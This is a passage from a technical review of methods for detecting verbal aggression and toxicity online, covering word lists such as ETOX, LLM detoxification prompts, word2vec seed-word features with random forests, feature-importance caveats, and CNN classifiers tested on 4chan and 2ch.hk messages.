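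*Hurtlex* also uses the HurtLex lexicon to compute features for a classifier of misogynistic tweets in English and Spanish. Unlike a plain list, a classifier trained on labelled messages can learn which categories of word are good evidence of misogyny.

ETOX, a detector from Meta that covers 200 languages, flags a sentence if it contains at least one entry from a word list. Its original purpose was to find machine translation errors that add an obscenity to a harmless sentence. Professional translators created the lists for *No Language Left Behind* (2022) from an initial English list, and could add words to suit their own culture. The median list has 143 entries, but Czech has 2,534 and Polish 2,004, largely because each word has so many forms.

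Costa-jussà and colleagues tested these lists on translations of 472,991 English sentences and asked native speakers to judge every flagged sentence in several languages. None of the 1,827 flagged Spanish sentences was a false alarm, and only one of the 898 flagged French sentences was. False alarms made up 35.8% of flagged sentences in Western Persian and 59.2% (29 of only 49) in Simplified Chinese. The Chinese and Persian lists evidently contain more words whose offensiveness depends on context. The test excluded Hindi, Thai and 25 other languages because the program could not reliably split their text into words.

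Even the Spanish result is weaker than it looks. The English sentences came from templates such as "I am a disabled parent", so one mistranslated word could produce hundreds of nearly identical flags. On a different set of more formal sentences, the lists flagged very little, and the native speakers confirmed only four toxic sentences in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages. The test for misses was also narrow, because the speakers looked only for forms of listed words that the program had failed to match and were told to ignore sentences they found toxic for any other reason. The miss rates, all below 3%, therefore don't account for insults made of ordinary words.

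Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, did count such insults. They had people label short speech recordings in 30 languages, then compared ETOX with a trained classifier on automatic transcripts. The classifier had an average F1 of 0.38, and ETOX had 0.19. ETOX found more than 80% of the profanity but did much worse on hate speech and on threats or bullying. These results may still overstate its recall, since the researchers chose many of the recordings in 28 of the languages because ETOX had flagged them.

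Meta has since moved further towards trained classifiers. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniTOX, which accepts text in 1,600 languages. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.86 over the 30 languages with labelled data, compared with 0.80 for the MuTox classifier. No test yet covers the other languages, so their speakers might still prefer a short word list that they can read and correct.

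### Word lists in prompts

Recent studies give lexicon matches to a language model, mostly so that it can rewrite toxic messages politely (detoxification). Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about detection.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, looked up each message in a lexicon for its language and put the matching words in the prompt for rewriting it. They matched whole words in English, stems in Russian and any sequence of characters in Chinese. They then scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 by multiplying three measures: how non-toxic a classifier judged it, how well it kept the original meaning, and how closely it resembled a human rewrite.

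Across 15 languages, GPT-3.5-turbo's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.32 when the prompt included a list of offensive words, and the newer GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 0.33 to 0.41. But GPT-4.1-mini's rewrites became more toxic on average, as their non-toxicity score fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Its overall score rose because it kept more of the original text. The list may not have caused these changes, because the prompt with the list also asked the model to keep the meaning and style, while the plain prompt only asked it to detoxify the sentence. A fairer test would have included that request in both prompts. Both models are also far behind current ones, which may benefit less from a list.

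Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, marked the listed words inside the message instead. Their first system with these marks scored 0.417, below a baseline's 0.495. Their final system scored 0.612 and came ninth in a competition. The improvement cannot be credited to the lexicon, because they had also trained the model further and added a classifier that sent toxic rewrites back for another attempt, and the organisers measured fluency differently. The system handled plain obscenity well but often failed on sarcasm and stereotypes, much as a word list would on its own.

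Both studies used the same collection of lexicons, which range from 133 entries for Hindi to about 141,000 for Russian. This difference in size probably matters less than it seems, because El Attar and colleagues found that a few very common obscenities accounted for most of the matches, while most other entries occurred rarely or never.

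## Measuring distance to known insults and classifying with a random forest

A program that uses a word list can only check whether a word is on it. If the list contains "muppet" but not "numpty", the program treats "numpty" like any harmless word, although people use the two in much the same way. With word embeddings, each word has a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the program measures how close that vector is to the vectors of a few typical insults, called seed words. A classifier such as a random forest then learns from labelled messages how to classify new ones from these measurements.

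### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Many older language programs treated words as numbered entries in a vocabulary. "Muppet" might be entry 4,071 and "numpty" entry 18,332, and the numbers would not show that the words are related. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now known as word2vec, which could learn useful word vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

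Word2vec starts with random vectors and improves them through a prediction task. In the version called skip-gram, the program goes through a large collection of text and uses each word to predict the words around it. In "what an absolute muppet you are", it would use "muppet" to predict "absolute" and "you", and with a wider window also "an" and "are". Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the quantity that training maximizes:

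(1/T) × Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), where j runs from −c to c, leaving out 0

T is the number of words in the text, wₜ is the word at position t, and c is the number of neighbours on each side. The probability of a neighbour o, given the word m in the middle, comes from the vectors:

p(o | m) = exp(uₒ · vₘ) / Σₓ exp(uₓ · vₘ)

Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the middle word and u for when it is a neighbour. The dot product uₒ · vₘ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add to 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the vectors to make the actual neighbours more probable. Since "muppet" and "numpty" both tend to follow "you absolute", their vectors move towards the same neighbour vectors and end up close together.

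With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or more, computing that denominator for every prediction takes too long. Mikolov and colleagues therefore proposed negative sampling, in which the program only has to distinguish the actual neighbour from k randomly drawn words:

log σ(uₒ · vₘ) + Σᵢ log σ(−uᵢ · vₘ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and i runs over the random words

Between 5 and 20 random words work well for small collections, and 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which appears next to almost every noun and so provides little information about any of them.

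After training, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real word vectors usually have a hundred numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. Some studies instead report a distance, usually 1 minus the cosine, so a similarity of 0.82 becomes a distance of 0.18.

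### Finding slang without labels

Word2vec needs no labelled messages because the correct answer to each prediction is already in the text. Researchers can therefore train it on millions of raw forum posts, including those with slang that is not yet in any lexicon.

For *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020) collected more than 30 million messages from the politics boards of 4chan and the similar site 8chan. They trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. The words closest to "cuck", an insult for men whom users consider weak, included "cuckold", with a similarity of 0.8, and "soyboy", "loser" and "weakling", each with 0.7. Someone who knew only one of these insults could find the others by looking up the words closest to it. *Go eat a bat, Chang!* (2020) trained a new model on /pol/ every week during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.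 The words nearest to "china" and "chinese" included slurs and mocking spellings such as "numba" for "number".

The same approach can uncover code words. The users who replaced slurs with company names in 2016 relied on words like "Skype" being almost always harmless. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) gives the example of a sentence about deporting "those foreign skypes", where the word appears in a position normally filled by the name of a group. To find words that play the same role as known slurs, the study trained embeddings on grammatical relations between words instead of on neighbouring words.

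The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) concludes that embeddings trained on relevant material, such as social media, had a clear advantage in detecting hate speech. On 2ch.hk, where "сажа" ("soot") often expresses disagreement, a vector learned from the forum's own posts would probably reflect that use, while one learned from newspapers would be closer to "smoke" and "chimney". Neither vector can distinguish the two meanings, because word2vec gives each spelling a single vector. Later models such as BERT avoid this by computing a word's vector from its context each time it appears.

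Words with similar vectors occur in similar contexts, but they may not be equally offensive. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) found a similarity of 0.77 between "jew" and a common slur for Jews in a word2vec model of /pol/. People write both words in sentences about the same group, so the neighbouring words overlap. A detector that flags everything close to the slur would also flag posts that merely mention Jews, including posts that defend them. Similarly, "idiot" may be close to "genius" because both often follow "you're a" or "what a".

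Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, measured how often such a search goes wrong. They started from 749 toxic words, searched for others with a similarity of at least 0.75 to any of them, and checked every candidate by hand. They rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant, even after removing ambiguous starting words such as "India", which would have led the program to the names of other countries. The search is very useful for updating a lexicon, but not reliable enough to add words without review.

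### From similarities to features

Messages have different numbers of words, but a random forest needs the same number of features for each message. The program therefore summarizes the words' similarities to a seed word by their mean, maximum and range. Suppose a message has three words, whose cosine similarities to one seed word are 0.82, 0.10 and 0.35. The mean is 1.27 / 3, or about 0.42. The maximum is 0.82, and the range, the maximum minus the minimum, is 0.72.

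The mean alone can fail to reveal an insult. A message of three words with a similarity of 0.42 each has the same mean as the first message, though none of its words is close to the seed. The range distinguishes the two messages, since it is 0 for the second. An insult at the end of a long, polite complaint also has little effect on the mean. Adding seven harmless words with a similarity of 0.10 each to the first message lowers its mean to 0.20 but leaves the maximum and the range unchanged.

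The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a single word. A message that quotes an insult to report it gets the same maximum as the original message. Long messages are also more likely to contain a word that happens to be fairly close to a seed. Using several summaries lets the classifier compensate for some of these faults.

Potapova and Gordeev list as features the sum, mean and range of the distances between the words of a message and the set of aggressive words, along with the message's length. The sum is hard to interpret alone because it grows with length. They don't explain how they measured the distance to a whole set. They could have used the nearest aggressive word or first averaged the vectors of all the aggressive words. If those words are quite different insults, their average may not be close to any of them, so the choice could affect the results.

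None of these summaries takes account of word order. They also miss expressions whose words are harmless separately, such as "keyboard warrior", unless the program treats the expression as a single token. Mikolov and colleagues find such phrases with a simple score:

score(a, b) = (count of "a b" − δ) / (count of a × count of b)

The constant δ stops the program from joining words that have occurred together only a few times. Suppose δ is 10, "keyboard" occurs 400 times, "warrior" 300 times and "keyboard warrior" 110 times. The score is 100 / 120,000, or about 0.0008. If "this is" occurs 9,010 times, "this" 50,000 times and "is" 80,000 times, its score is only about 0.000002. The program joins the pairs that score above a chosen threshold, and each joined phrase gets its own vector.

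### How a random forest decides

A decision tree classifies a message using a series of questions about its features, such as "Is the maximum similarity above 0.6?" and "Is the message shorter than 12 words?" Each answer leads to another question or to a label. The program chooses questions that separate the training messages well by label.

Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group of messages is. For each label, the program multiplies the share of messages with that label by the share without it, then adds up the results:

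Gini = Σⱼ pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ)

Take ten messages, of which five are aggressive. Their impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, the highest possible value with two labels. Now suppose the question about maximum similarity divides them like this:

| | Aggressive | Not aggressive | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum similarity above 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Maximum similarity 0.6 or lower | 1 | 4 | 0.32 |

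Each group has an impurity of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The average, weighted by group size, is also 0.32, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.18. A split that put one aggressive message in a group of its own would make that group pure, but the other nine messages would be mixed and the weighted average would be 0.44, so the program would choose the first split. It then divides each of the resulting groups in the same way.

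If a tree keeps growing until every group contains only one class, it fits its training messages almost perfectly, including any mislabelled ones, but may make many mistakes on new messages. Breiman (2001) reduced this problem in *Random Forests* by growing many different trees and taking a vote among them.

He made the trees differ in two ways. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the training messages, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, so some messages appear more than once and about a third do not appear at all. At each split, the program also considers only a small random selection of the features. One tree may split first on message length because the maximum similarity wasn't in its selection. When a new message arrives, every tree labels it, and the forest chooses the label with the most votes.

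The forests did much better than their trees. On one of Breiman's datasets, which contained 208 sonar measurements, the individual trees were wrong 31.7% of the time on average, while the forest of 100 trees was wrong 15.9% of the time. He also derived an upper limit on a forest's error rate:

error ≤ ρ × (1 − s²) / s²

The strength s is the average margin by which votes for the correct label exceed votes for the wrong one, and ρ measures how strongly the trees' errors are correlated. The limit is loose, but it shows why the random selection helps. If s stays the same, halving ρ halves the limit. A forest whose features all summarize the same few distances may benefit less, because its trees have similar information even when they use different features.

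Breiman's method can also be tested without a separate test set. Only the trees whose training samples left out a message vote on its class, and the error rate of these votes is a fair estimate of performance on new messages. This helps when labels are scarce, because every labelled message can be used for both training and testing.

The Python library scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting their votes. If three trees give a message probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 of being aggressive, a vote would classify it as not aggressive by two to one. The average is 0.57, so scikit-learn would flag it. With fully grown trees the two methods nearly always agree, because almost all the final groups are pure and the probabilities are 0 or 1.

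### A detector for 4chan and 2ch.hk

Gordeev (2016) combined these methods in *Automatic verbal aggression detection for Russian and American imageboards*. He first collected 654,047 messages from 4chan and 1,148,692 from 2ch.hk to train the embeddings. He cites an average of 15 words per 4chan message, so the English collection had about 10 million words, roughly a hundredth of the news text that Mikolov and colleagues used in their main experiments.

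He removed very common words, such as "the" and "you". He reduced the other words to their stems, because with so little text many word forms would otherwise have been too rare to get good vectors. He then joined pairs of words that form set phrases, and trained one word2vec model for each forum.

If the program also removes common words from the messages it classifies, it can lose differences in meaning. The standard English list in NLTK, the toolkit he used, includes "you", "are", "I", "am" and "not", so "You are a muppet" and "I am not a muppet" would both become "muppet" and get identical similarities. Voué and colleagues kept such words when they trained their embeddings.

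Two trained linguists helped label 1,027 English and 1,308 Russian messages. Gordeev chose two obscene English words and five Russian words as seeds. For each message he computed the average, maximum and minimum distance to the seeds, and the same three figures for distances between the message's own words. He also included the average, maximum and minimum lengths of words and messages. He trained a random forest on 90% of the labelled messages, leaving about 103 English and 131 Russian messages for testing.

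Gordeev also tried to choose the seed words automatically with k-means clustering, which divides words into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly assigning each word to the nearest group centre and then recalculating the centres. If insults had formed their own group, it could have served as the seed set, but he reports no improvement and does not explain why. One reason may be that clusters form around a subject, such as a nationality or a political party, and contain both hostile and neutral words, as the overlap between slurs and neutral names suggests. Ali and colleagues had similar trouble nine years later with a different clustering method, which produced many false positives.

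The random forest labelled 88.40% of the English test messages correctly and 59.13% of the Russian ones. Both figures are uncertain because the test sets were small. Gordeev attributed the Russian result partly to the language's many word forms. He considered the English result decent and thought the method might be usable in practice after more testing.

Both results are hard to judge because Gordeev does not report precision, recall, or the share of test messages that were aggressive. If half of the Russian messages were aggressive, 59% would be a little better than guessing. If 60% had the same label, a program that always gave that label would have done slightly better than the forest.

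The method's success in English may have depended largely on the seeds. When Potapova and Gordeev used the forest to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it got only 58.39% right. They acknowledged that they had failed to find a good set of words for that task. Two obscenities may be enough for a forum where insults are frequent and crude, but praise and criticism of films use a much wider vocabulary.

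More recent work suggests that better lists of known insults help a random forest. Ali and colleagues trained forests on tweets that other researchers had labelled, using word lists as features. With the original 749 words, the forest found 74% of the hateful or abusive tweets, and 74% of its flags were correct. Expanding the list to 1,433 words using BERT embeddings raised recall to 93% and precision to 86%. They report that accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, but the 79% is inconsistent with their other results. The original forest correctly identified 74% of the abusive tweets and 62% of the normal ones, so its accuracy must have been between 62% and 74%. Either the improvement was larger than they claim, or another figure in the table is wrong.

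### What the feature weights mean

Gordeev also published the weight of each feature in his forests. The weights for each language add up to 1.

| Feature | English (4chan) | Russian (2ch.hk) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of distances to the seeds | 0.157 | 0.158 |
| Distance of the closest word to the seeds | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| Average distance to the seeds | 0.122 | 0.158 |
| Average distance between words in the message | 0.109 | 0.150 |
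| Average word length | 0.139 | 0.037 |
| All other features | 0.316 | 0.341 |

He doesn't define the weights, but they are probably the ones scikit-learn computes by default. Whenever a tree splits on a feature, scikit-learn credits the feature with the reduction in impurity, giving more credit for splits that involve more messages. It then adds up the credit over all the trees and scales the totals to sum to 1.

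The weights are scaled to add up to 1 even in a forest that learned mostly accidental patterns in its training messages, so they cannot show whether a forest works. For example, the range has almost the same weight in English, where the forest was right 88% of the time, as in Russian, where it was right 59% of the time.

Average word length has nearly four times as much weight in English as in Russian. The weight doesn't show whether the classifier treated short or long words as a sign of aggression, but aggressive posts on 4chan may use shorter words, since many English obscenities have four letters. The weight also doesn't show how much accuracy would fall without the feature. If word length mattered only because obscenities are short, the distances to the seeds might already provide most of the same information.

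Correlated features make the weights especially hard to interpret, and several of Gordeev's are correlated by construction. The range is the maximum distance minus the minimum, and a message with one word very close to the seeds also tends to have a lower average distance. When two features contain the same information, a tree can use either. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) shows mathematically that even in a simple model, two trees can then divide the importance between the two features very differently. Averaging over many trees helps, but Gordeev doesn't give the number of trees, and scikit-learn's default in those years was only ten, later raised to 100. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the division of importance between interchangeable features can depend on how the program builds its trees, so it need not reflect any real difference between the features.

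A feature with no effect of its own can even get the highest weight. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated data with five features, in which the outcome was the sum of two of them plus random noise and the other three had no effect. They set the correlation between the two causes at 0.5 and all other correlations between features at 0.8. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the three irrelevant features got the highest weights, because each was closely correlated with both causes and so had a slightly higher covariance with the outcome (1.6) than either cause did (1.5).

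There is no simple rule for correcting the weights. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that importance measures favour correlated features, but *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* describes another study in which forests seemed to favour uncorrelated features unless the effect was large.

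Permutation importance, another common measure, is the drop in accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among the messages. It has a similar problem, because the forest can get the lost information from a correlated feature. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a forest that classifies breast tumours is right 97% of the time, yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, which would suggest that no feature matters much. The example then keeps one feature from each group of correlated features and trains a new forest, which is still right 97% of the time.

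Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, propose removing all features correlated with the feature being assessed, then comparing forests with and without that feature. In their data on wheat seeds, the original importance of a seed's compactness was close to zero, because compactness is calculated from the area and perimeter, which were also in the data. The corrected value was small but no longer negligible. The range in Gordeev's table is likewise calculated from the maximum and minimum distances.

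It is safer to add up the weights of related features, because the total depends less on how the trees divided the weight among them. The three listed features based on the seeds have a combined weight of 0.436 in English and 0.472 in Russian, which suggests that both forests relied heavily on the seeds. Gordeev could have tested whether word length helped in English by retraining the forest without it and comparing the results.

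### Adding information about users

A message may be easier to interpret if the program also knows something about its writer. Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Mean Birds* with a random forest on Twitter data. In the summer of 2016, they collected about a million random tweets and 650,000 with hashtags linked to bullying and hate. They started their list of hashtags with #GamerGate, the name of a controversy about video games that included threats of rape and murder.

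Five crowd workers read each batch of 5 to 10 tweets by one user and labelled the user, rather than each tweet, as an aggressor, a bully, a spammer or normal. An aggressor had posted at least one negative tweet meant to harm or insult someone, while a bully had done so repeatedly on the same topic. Of the 1,303 batches, 60.3% came from normal users, 31.8% from spammers, 4.5% from bullies and 3.4% from aggressors. Agreement among the workers was moderate, at 0.54.

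The researchers computed 30 features. Ten described the user's account and habits, such as the account's age and the time between posts. Nine described the text, including hashtags, capital letters, sentiment and offensive words. The other eleven described the user's position in the network, such as the number of followers and how often the user followed them back.

One of the text features was the average of the word2vec vectors of all the words in a text. Its values for aggressors and bullies did not differ significantly from those for normal users, so the researchers left it out of the random forest. Averaging probably hid the difference, because one hostile tweet was enough for someone to be labelled an aggressor, but up to nine ordinary tweets in the same batch could dilute it. The feature also used a general-purpose model and no seed words, so this result doesn't show that Gordeev's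 features would have failed. The researchers also dropped their scores for hateful words and curses because the differences were not significant, although a feature that cannot separate the groups alone may still help a forest when combined with others.

The strongest features described users and their networks. With spammers removed, the top three were the ratio of followers to friends (the accounts a user follows), the number of friends and the number of followers. These three features carry largely the same information, but the ranking scored each feature separately, so the overlap did not lower their scores. Among text features, only the numbers of hashtags and links made the top twelve.

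The forest of ten trees classified 91.08% of users correctly after spammers were removed. This figure is higher than Gordeev's English result, but labelling every remaining user normal would have been correct about 88% of the time. The forest found 60.9% of the bullies but only 11.4% of the aggressors, and 30.4% of the users it labelled aggressors were aggressors. The data contained about 44 aggressors, so the forest found about five of them and mislabelled about eleven other users as aggressors.

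The researchers improved these figures by balancing the training data. They created artificial examples of bullies and aggressors and removed some of the normal users. The forest then found 40% of the aggressors in a separate test, but a tenth of the data contains only four or five aggressors, so 40% probably means two out of five.

The low recall for aggressors suggests that user data may not solve the problem. Bullies were easier to find, perhaps because repeated attacks leave a clearer pattern in someone's activity than a single insult does. The approach is also hard to use on imageboards, which have no follower networks. According to a study that Gordeev cites, only about 4% of posts there carry a tripcode, an optional code that lets others recognize the same writer. On sites with accounts, combining message text and user data is still uncommon. Mane and colleagues reviewed research published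 from 2018 to early 2024 and found that most studies either detect aggressive content or analyse the behaviour of aggressive users, and that few do both.

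## Classifying with a convolutional neural network

Gordeev designed every feature of his random forest by hand and chose the seed words himself. A convolutional neural network (CNN) starts from the same kind of word vectors but learns its own features from the labelled messages, so it needs no seed words. It can also respond to phrases and word order, but it has far more parameters to learn, which is a problem when labelled messages are scarce.

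Researchers first used CNNs to recognise images. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) showed that a small CNN with little tuning could match or beat more complicated methods at classifying sentences, and many people building toxicity detectors copied its design.

### From words to a label

The program first looks up each word's vector and stacks the vectors in a table, with one row per word. Kim's vectors had 300 numbers each, so a five-word message becomes a table of 5 rows and 300 columns.

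A filter is a set of weights that the program slides down this table, covering a fixed number of adjacent words at each step. If the filter is h words wide, its output at word i is:

cᵢ = f(w · [xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, …, xᵢ₊ₕ₋₁] + b)

The bracketed term is the vectors of the h words joined end to end. The filter w has one weight for each number in that joined vector, so a filter two words wide has 600 weights. The network also learns the constant b, known as the bias. Kim's function f replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

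The dot product is a sum, so it splits into one contribution from each word. Suppose a filter two words wide, with a bias of −0.1, passes over "You absolute muppet, read it" (ignoring the comma):

| Words | From the first word | From the second word | Output after adding the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| you absolute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| absolute muppet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| muppet read | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
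| read it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Max pooling keeps only the highest of the four outputs, 0.7. Every message therefore yields one number per filter, regardless of its length. Kim used 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), so 300 numbers represented each sentence.

The output layer multiplies these numbers by another set of weights to get a score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a is the score for "aggressive" and n the score for "not aggressive", then:

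p(aggressive) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(n))

With a = 1.2 and n = 0.2, the probability is 0.73.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than guesses. The program measures the error with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people labelled the message aggressive and 1.31 if they did not. The program takes a small batch of messages (50 in Kim's case) and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, over many batches.

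Pooling keeps only the highest output from each filter, so only the words that produced that output affect how the filter changes. Suppose the message is labelled aggressive and a high value from this filter raises the output layer's score for aggression. The update then strengthens the filter's response to "absolute muppet". It also strengthens the response to "absolute numpty", even if that phrase never occurs in the training messages, because the two insults have similar vectors.

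### What the filters pick up and what pooling discards

In the example, the reversed phrase "muppet absolute" would score only 0.2, because each position in the filter has its own weights. Averages of distances do not depend on word order.

A filter can also learn that one word cancels another. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examines networks trained on customer reviews. One filter gave "'m really pleased" a score of 9.5 and "'m not pleased" a score of 4.24, because "really" contributed 1.86 and "not" contributed −3.4. With enough examples, a filter in an aggression detector could learn to score "not a muppet" below "such a muppet". Gordeev's forest could not have learned this if his program removed "not" from the messages.

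A single filter can respond to phrases that have little in common. In a network trained on reviews of businesses, Jacovi and colleagues found a filter for praise that responded to both "am so grateful" and "go wrong when". Reviewers nearly always wrote "go wrong" after "can't" or "won't", so the words were good evidence of a happy customer. The filter would respond the same way to a complaint that things go wrong when the restaurant is busy.

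Pooling keeps only each filter's highest value, discarding the position of the words that produced it and any repetitions. A filter may give the same value to a message with six insults as to a message with one. It may also give that value to a message that only quotes the insult, as can happen with the forest's maximum similarity. In "'You absolute muppet' is no way to greet a beginner", other filters might respond to "no way to", but the output layer receives only a list of maximum values, which doesn't show how the phrases were connected.

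Filters also miss connections between distant words. In "Nobody here thinks that you, of all people, are a muppet", no filter five words wide covers both "nobody" and "muppet". *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) points out that a comment's toxicity often depends on words much earlier in the comment, which is a particular problem when the comment is longer than 50 words.

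Despite these losses, max pooling is a sensible choice. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared it with several alternatives, including keeping the highest few values or the highest value from each part of the sentence. A single maximum consistently worked best. Averaging did much worse on the two datasets where they tried it, perhaps for the same reason that an average distance can hide a short insult in a long message.

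Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest value, even if nothing in the message matches the filter. However, the network seems to learn to ignore weak values. When Jacovi and colleagues set the weak values, about 44% of the total, to zero, accuracy on film reviews rose slightly.

### Choosing the word vectors

The vectors can start as random numbers or come from a model such as word2vec, in which case training can adjust them or leave them fixed. On film reviews, Kim's network classified 76.1% of sentences correctly with random vectors adjusted in training, 81.0% with fixed word2vec vectors and 81.5% with adjusted ones. The half-point gain from adjustment is small, but Zhang and Wallace also found adjusted vectors better on all nine of their datasets.

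Adjusting the word vectors during training can also separate opposites, which word2vec tends to place close together. In Kim's fixed vectors, the word closest to "bad" was "good", but after training on film reviews it was "terrible". An aggression detector could separate "idiot" from "genius" in the same way. However, training adjusts only the vectors of words that appear in the labelled messages. If those messages include "muppet" but not "numpty", the vector for "muppet" may move away from the one for "numpty", leaving the network less able to treat the two words alike.

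This is one reason to keep the vectors fixed when there are few labelled messages. Park and Fung (2017) kept them fixed in *One-step and Two-step Classification for Abusive Language Detection on Twitter* because they considered their dataset of about 18,000 tweets small. But in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) started their CNN from random vectors because these worked better in preliminary tests, so both approaches are worth trying.

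### Words or characters

A network that works on words has no useful vector for a new spelling such as "mupp3t". A character-level CNN avoids this problem by sliding its filters over letters, digits and punctuation. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) represented each character as one of 70 symbols and used six layers of filters, so that later layers could combine the patterns found by earlier ones.

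A character network has to learn even common words from scratch, which takes a lot of data. When trained on 120,000 news articles, the larger of Zhang and colleagues' two networks misclassified 12.82% of test articles, while a simple classifier using weighted counts of words and phrases misclassified 7.64%. With 3.6 million Amazon reviews, the network did better, misclassifying 5.51% of test reviews compared with the simple classifier's 8.46%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that character networks might suit careless or unusual spelling, but acknowledged that their experiments did not show this directly.

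Deep character-level networks are also slow. Johnson and Zhang (2016) found in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* that a shallow word-level CNN needed more storage than a very deep character-level one but ran much faster.

Park and Fung combined words and characters as input to a CNN that labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither. It had an F1 of 0.827, compared with 0.816 for a CNN that used only words and 0.811 for one that used only characters. Combining the two is appealing because people disguise words and invent new ones when they write abuse, but the gain was only about one point. Logistic regression on short sequences of characters nearly matched the combined CNN, with an F1 of 0.824, when the task was split into two steps. One classifier separated abusive tweets from the rest, and another sorted the abusive ones into racist and sexist.

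### Filters and overfitting

Zhang and Wallace tested filters of different widths on film reviews, using 100 filters each time. Accuracy was 77.9% with filters one word wide, 80.5% with three words, 81.7% with seven and 80.9% with thirty. The best width differed between datasets, and they recommend trying widths from one to ten words. Insults are often shorter than opinions about a film, so a detector might do well with narrower filters. Zhang and Wallace also suggest using 100 to 600 filters per width, since more than 600 brought little improvement and often reduced accuracy.

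Their most useful finding may be how much results vary by chance. When they repeated the whole procedure with the same data and settings, average accuracy varied by up to 1.5 points because the network starts from random weights. A one-point difference between two versions, each trained once, is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

The number of weights also makes overfitting likely. Kim's 300 filters had 360,000 weights, and he had only about 10,000 film reviews. He tried to prevent overfitting in three ways. He used dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled values to zero at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. He also limited the size of the weights in the output layer and used held-out sentences to decide when to stop training. Kim reported that dropout improved performance by 2% to 4% in relative terms, but Zhang and Wallace found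 that it hardly helped.

A network can use dropout and score well on a test set without having learned sensible patterns. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined a CNN, with filters one and two words wide, that detected aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Only 329 of about 4,900 labelled tweets were aggressive. The researchers hid one word at a time and measured how the network's score changed. Among the 419 tweets it classified as aggressive, the most influential word was "on" in 24 cases and "a" in 15.

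They then inserted "on" into the 800 tweets where it sounded most natural, and the CNN changed its classification of about 36 of them from non-aggressive to aggressive. Removing "on" and "a" from the input would fix only the errors that someone had already noticed. Instead, Zhong and colleagues had experts highlight the words that made each tweet aggressive and trained a different type of network to focus on them. This network changed its decision on only about 23 of the 800 tweets. Its average F1 was almost the same as the CNN's (0.698 against 0.694), so F1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

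### The forest and the CNN on 4chan and 2ch.hk

Potapova and Gordeev compared a CNN with the random forest in 2016. They followed Kim's design but used two filter widths instead of three. Their word vectors came from about 1,089,000 messages from 4chan and 974,654 from 2ch.hk, and were adjusted during training. They also trained a CNN on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and combined the two networks in a third version. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

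| Test | Random forest | CNN, words | CNN, parts of speech | Both CNNs joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan (English) | 88.40 | 81.39 | 81.17 | 81.22 |
| 2ch.hk (Russian) | 59.13 | 66.68 | 62.37 | 64.53 |
| Film reviews (English) | 58.39 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

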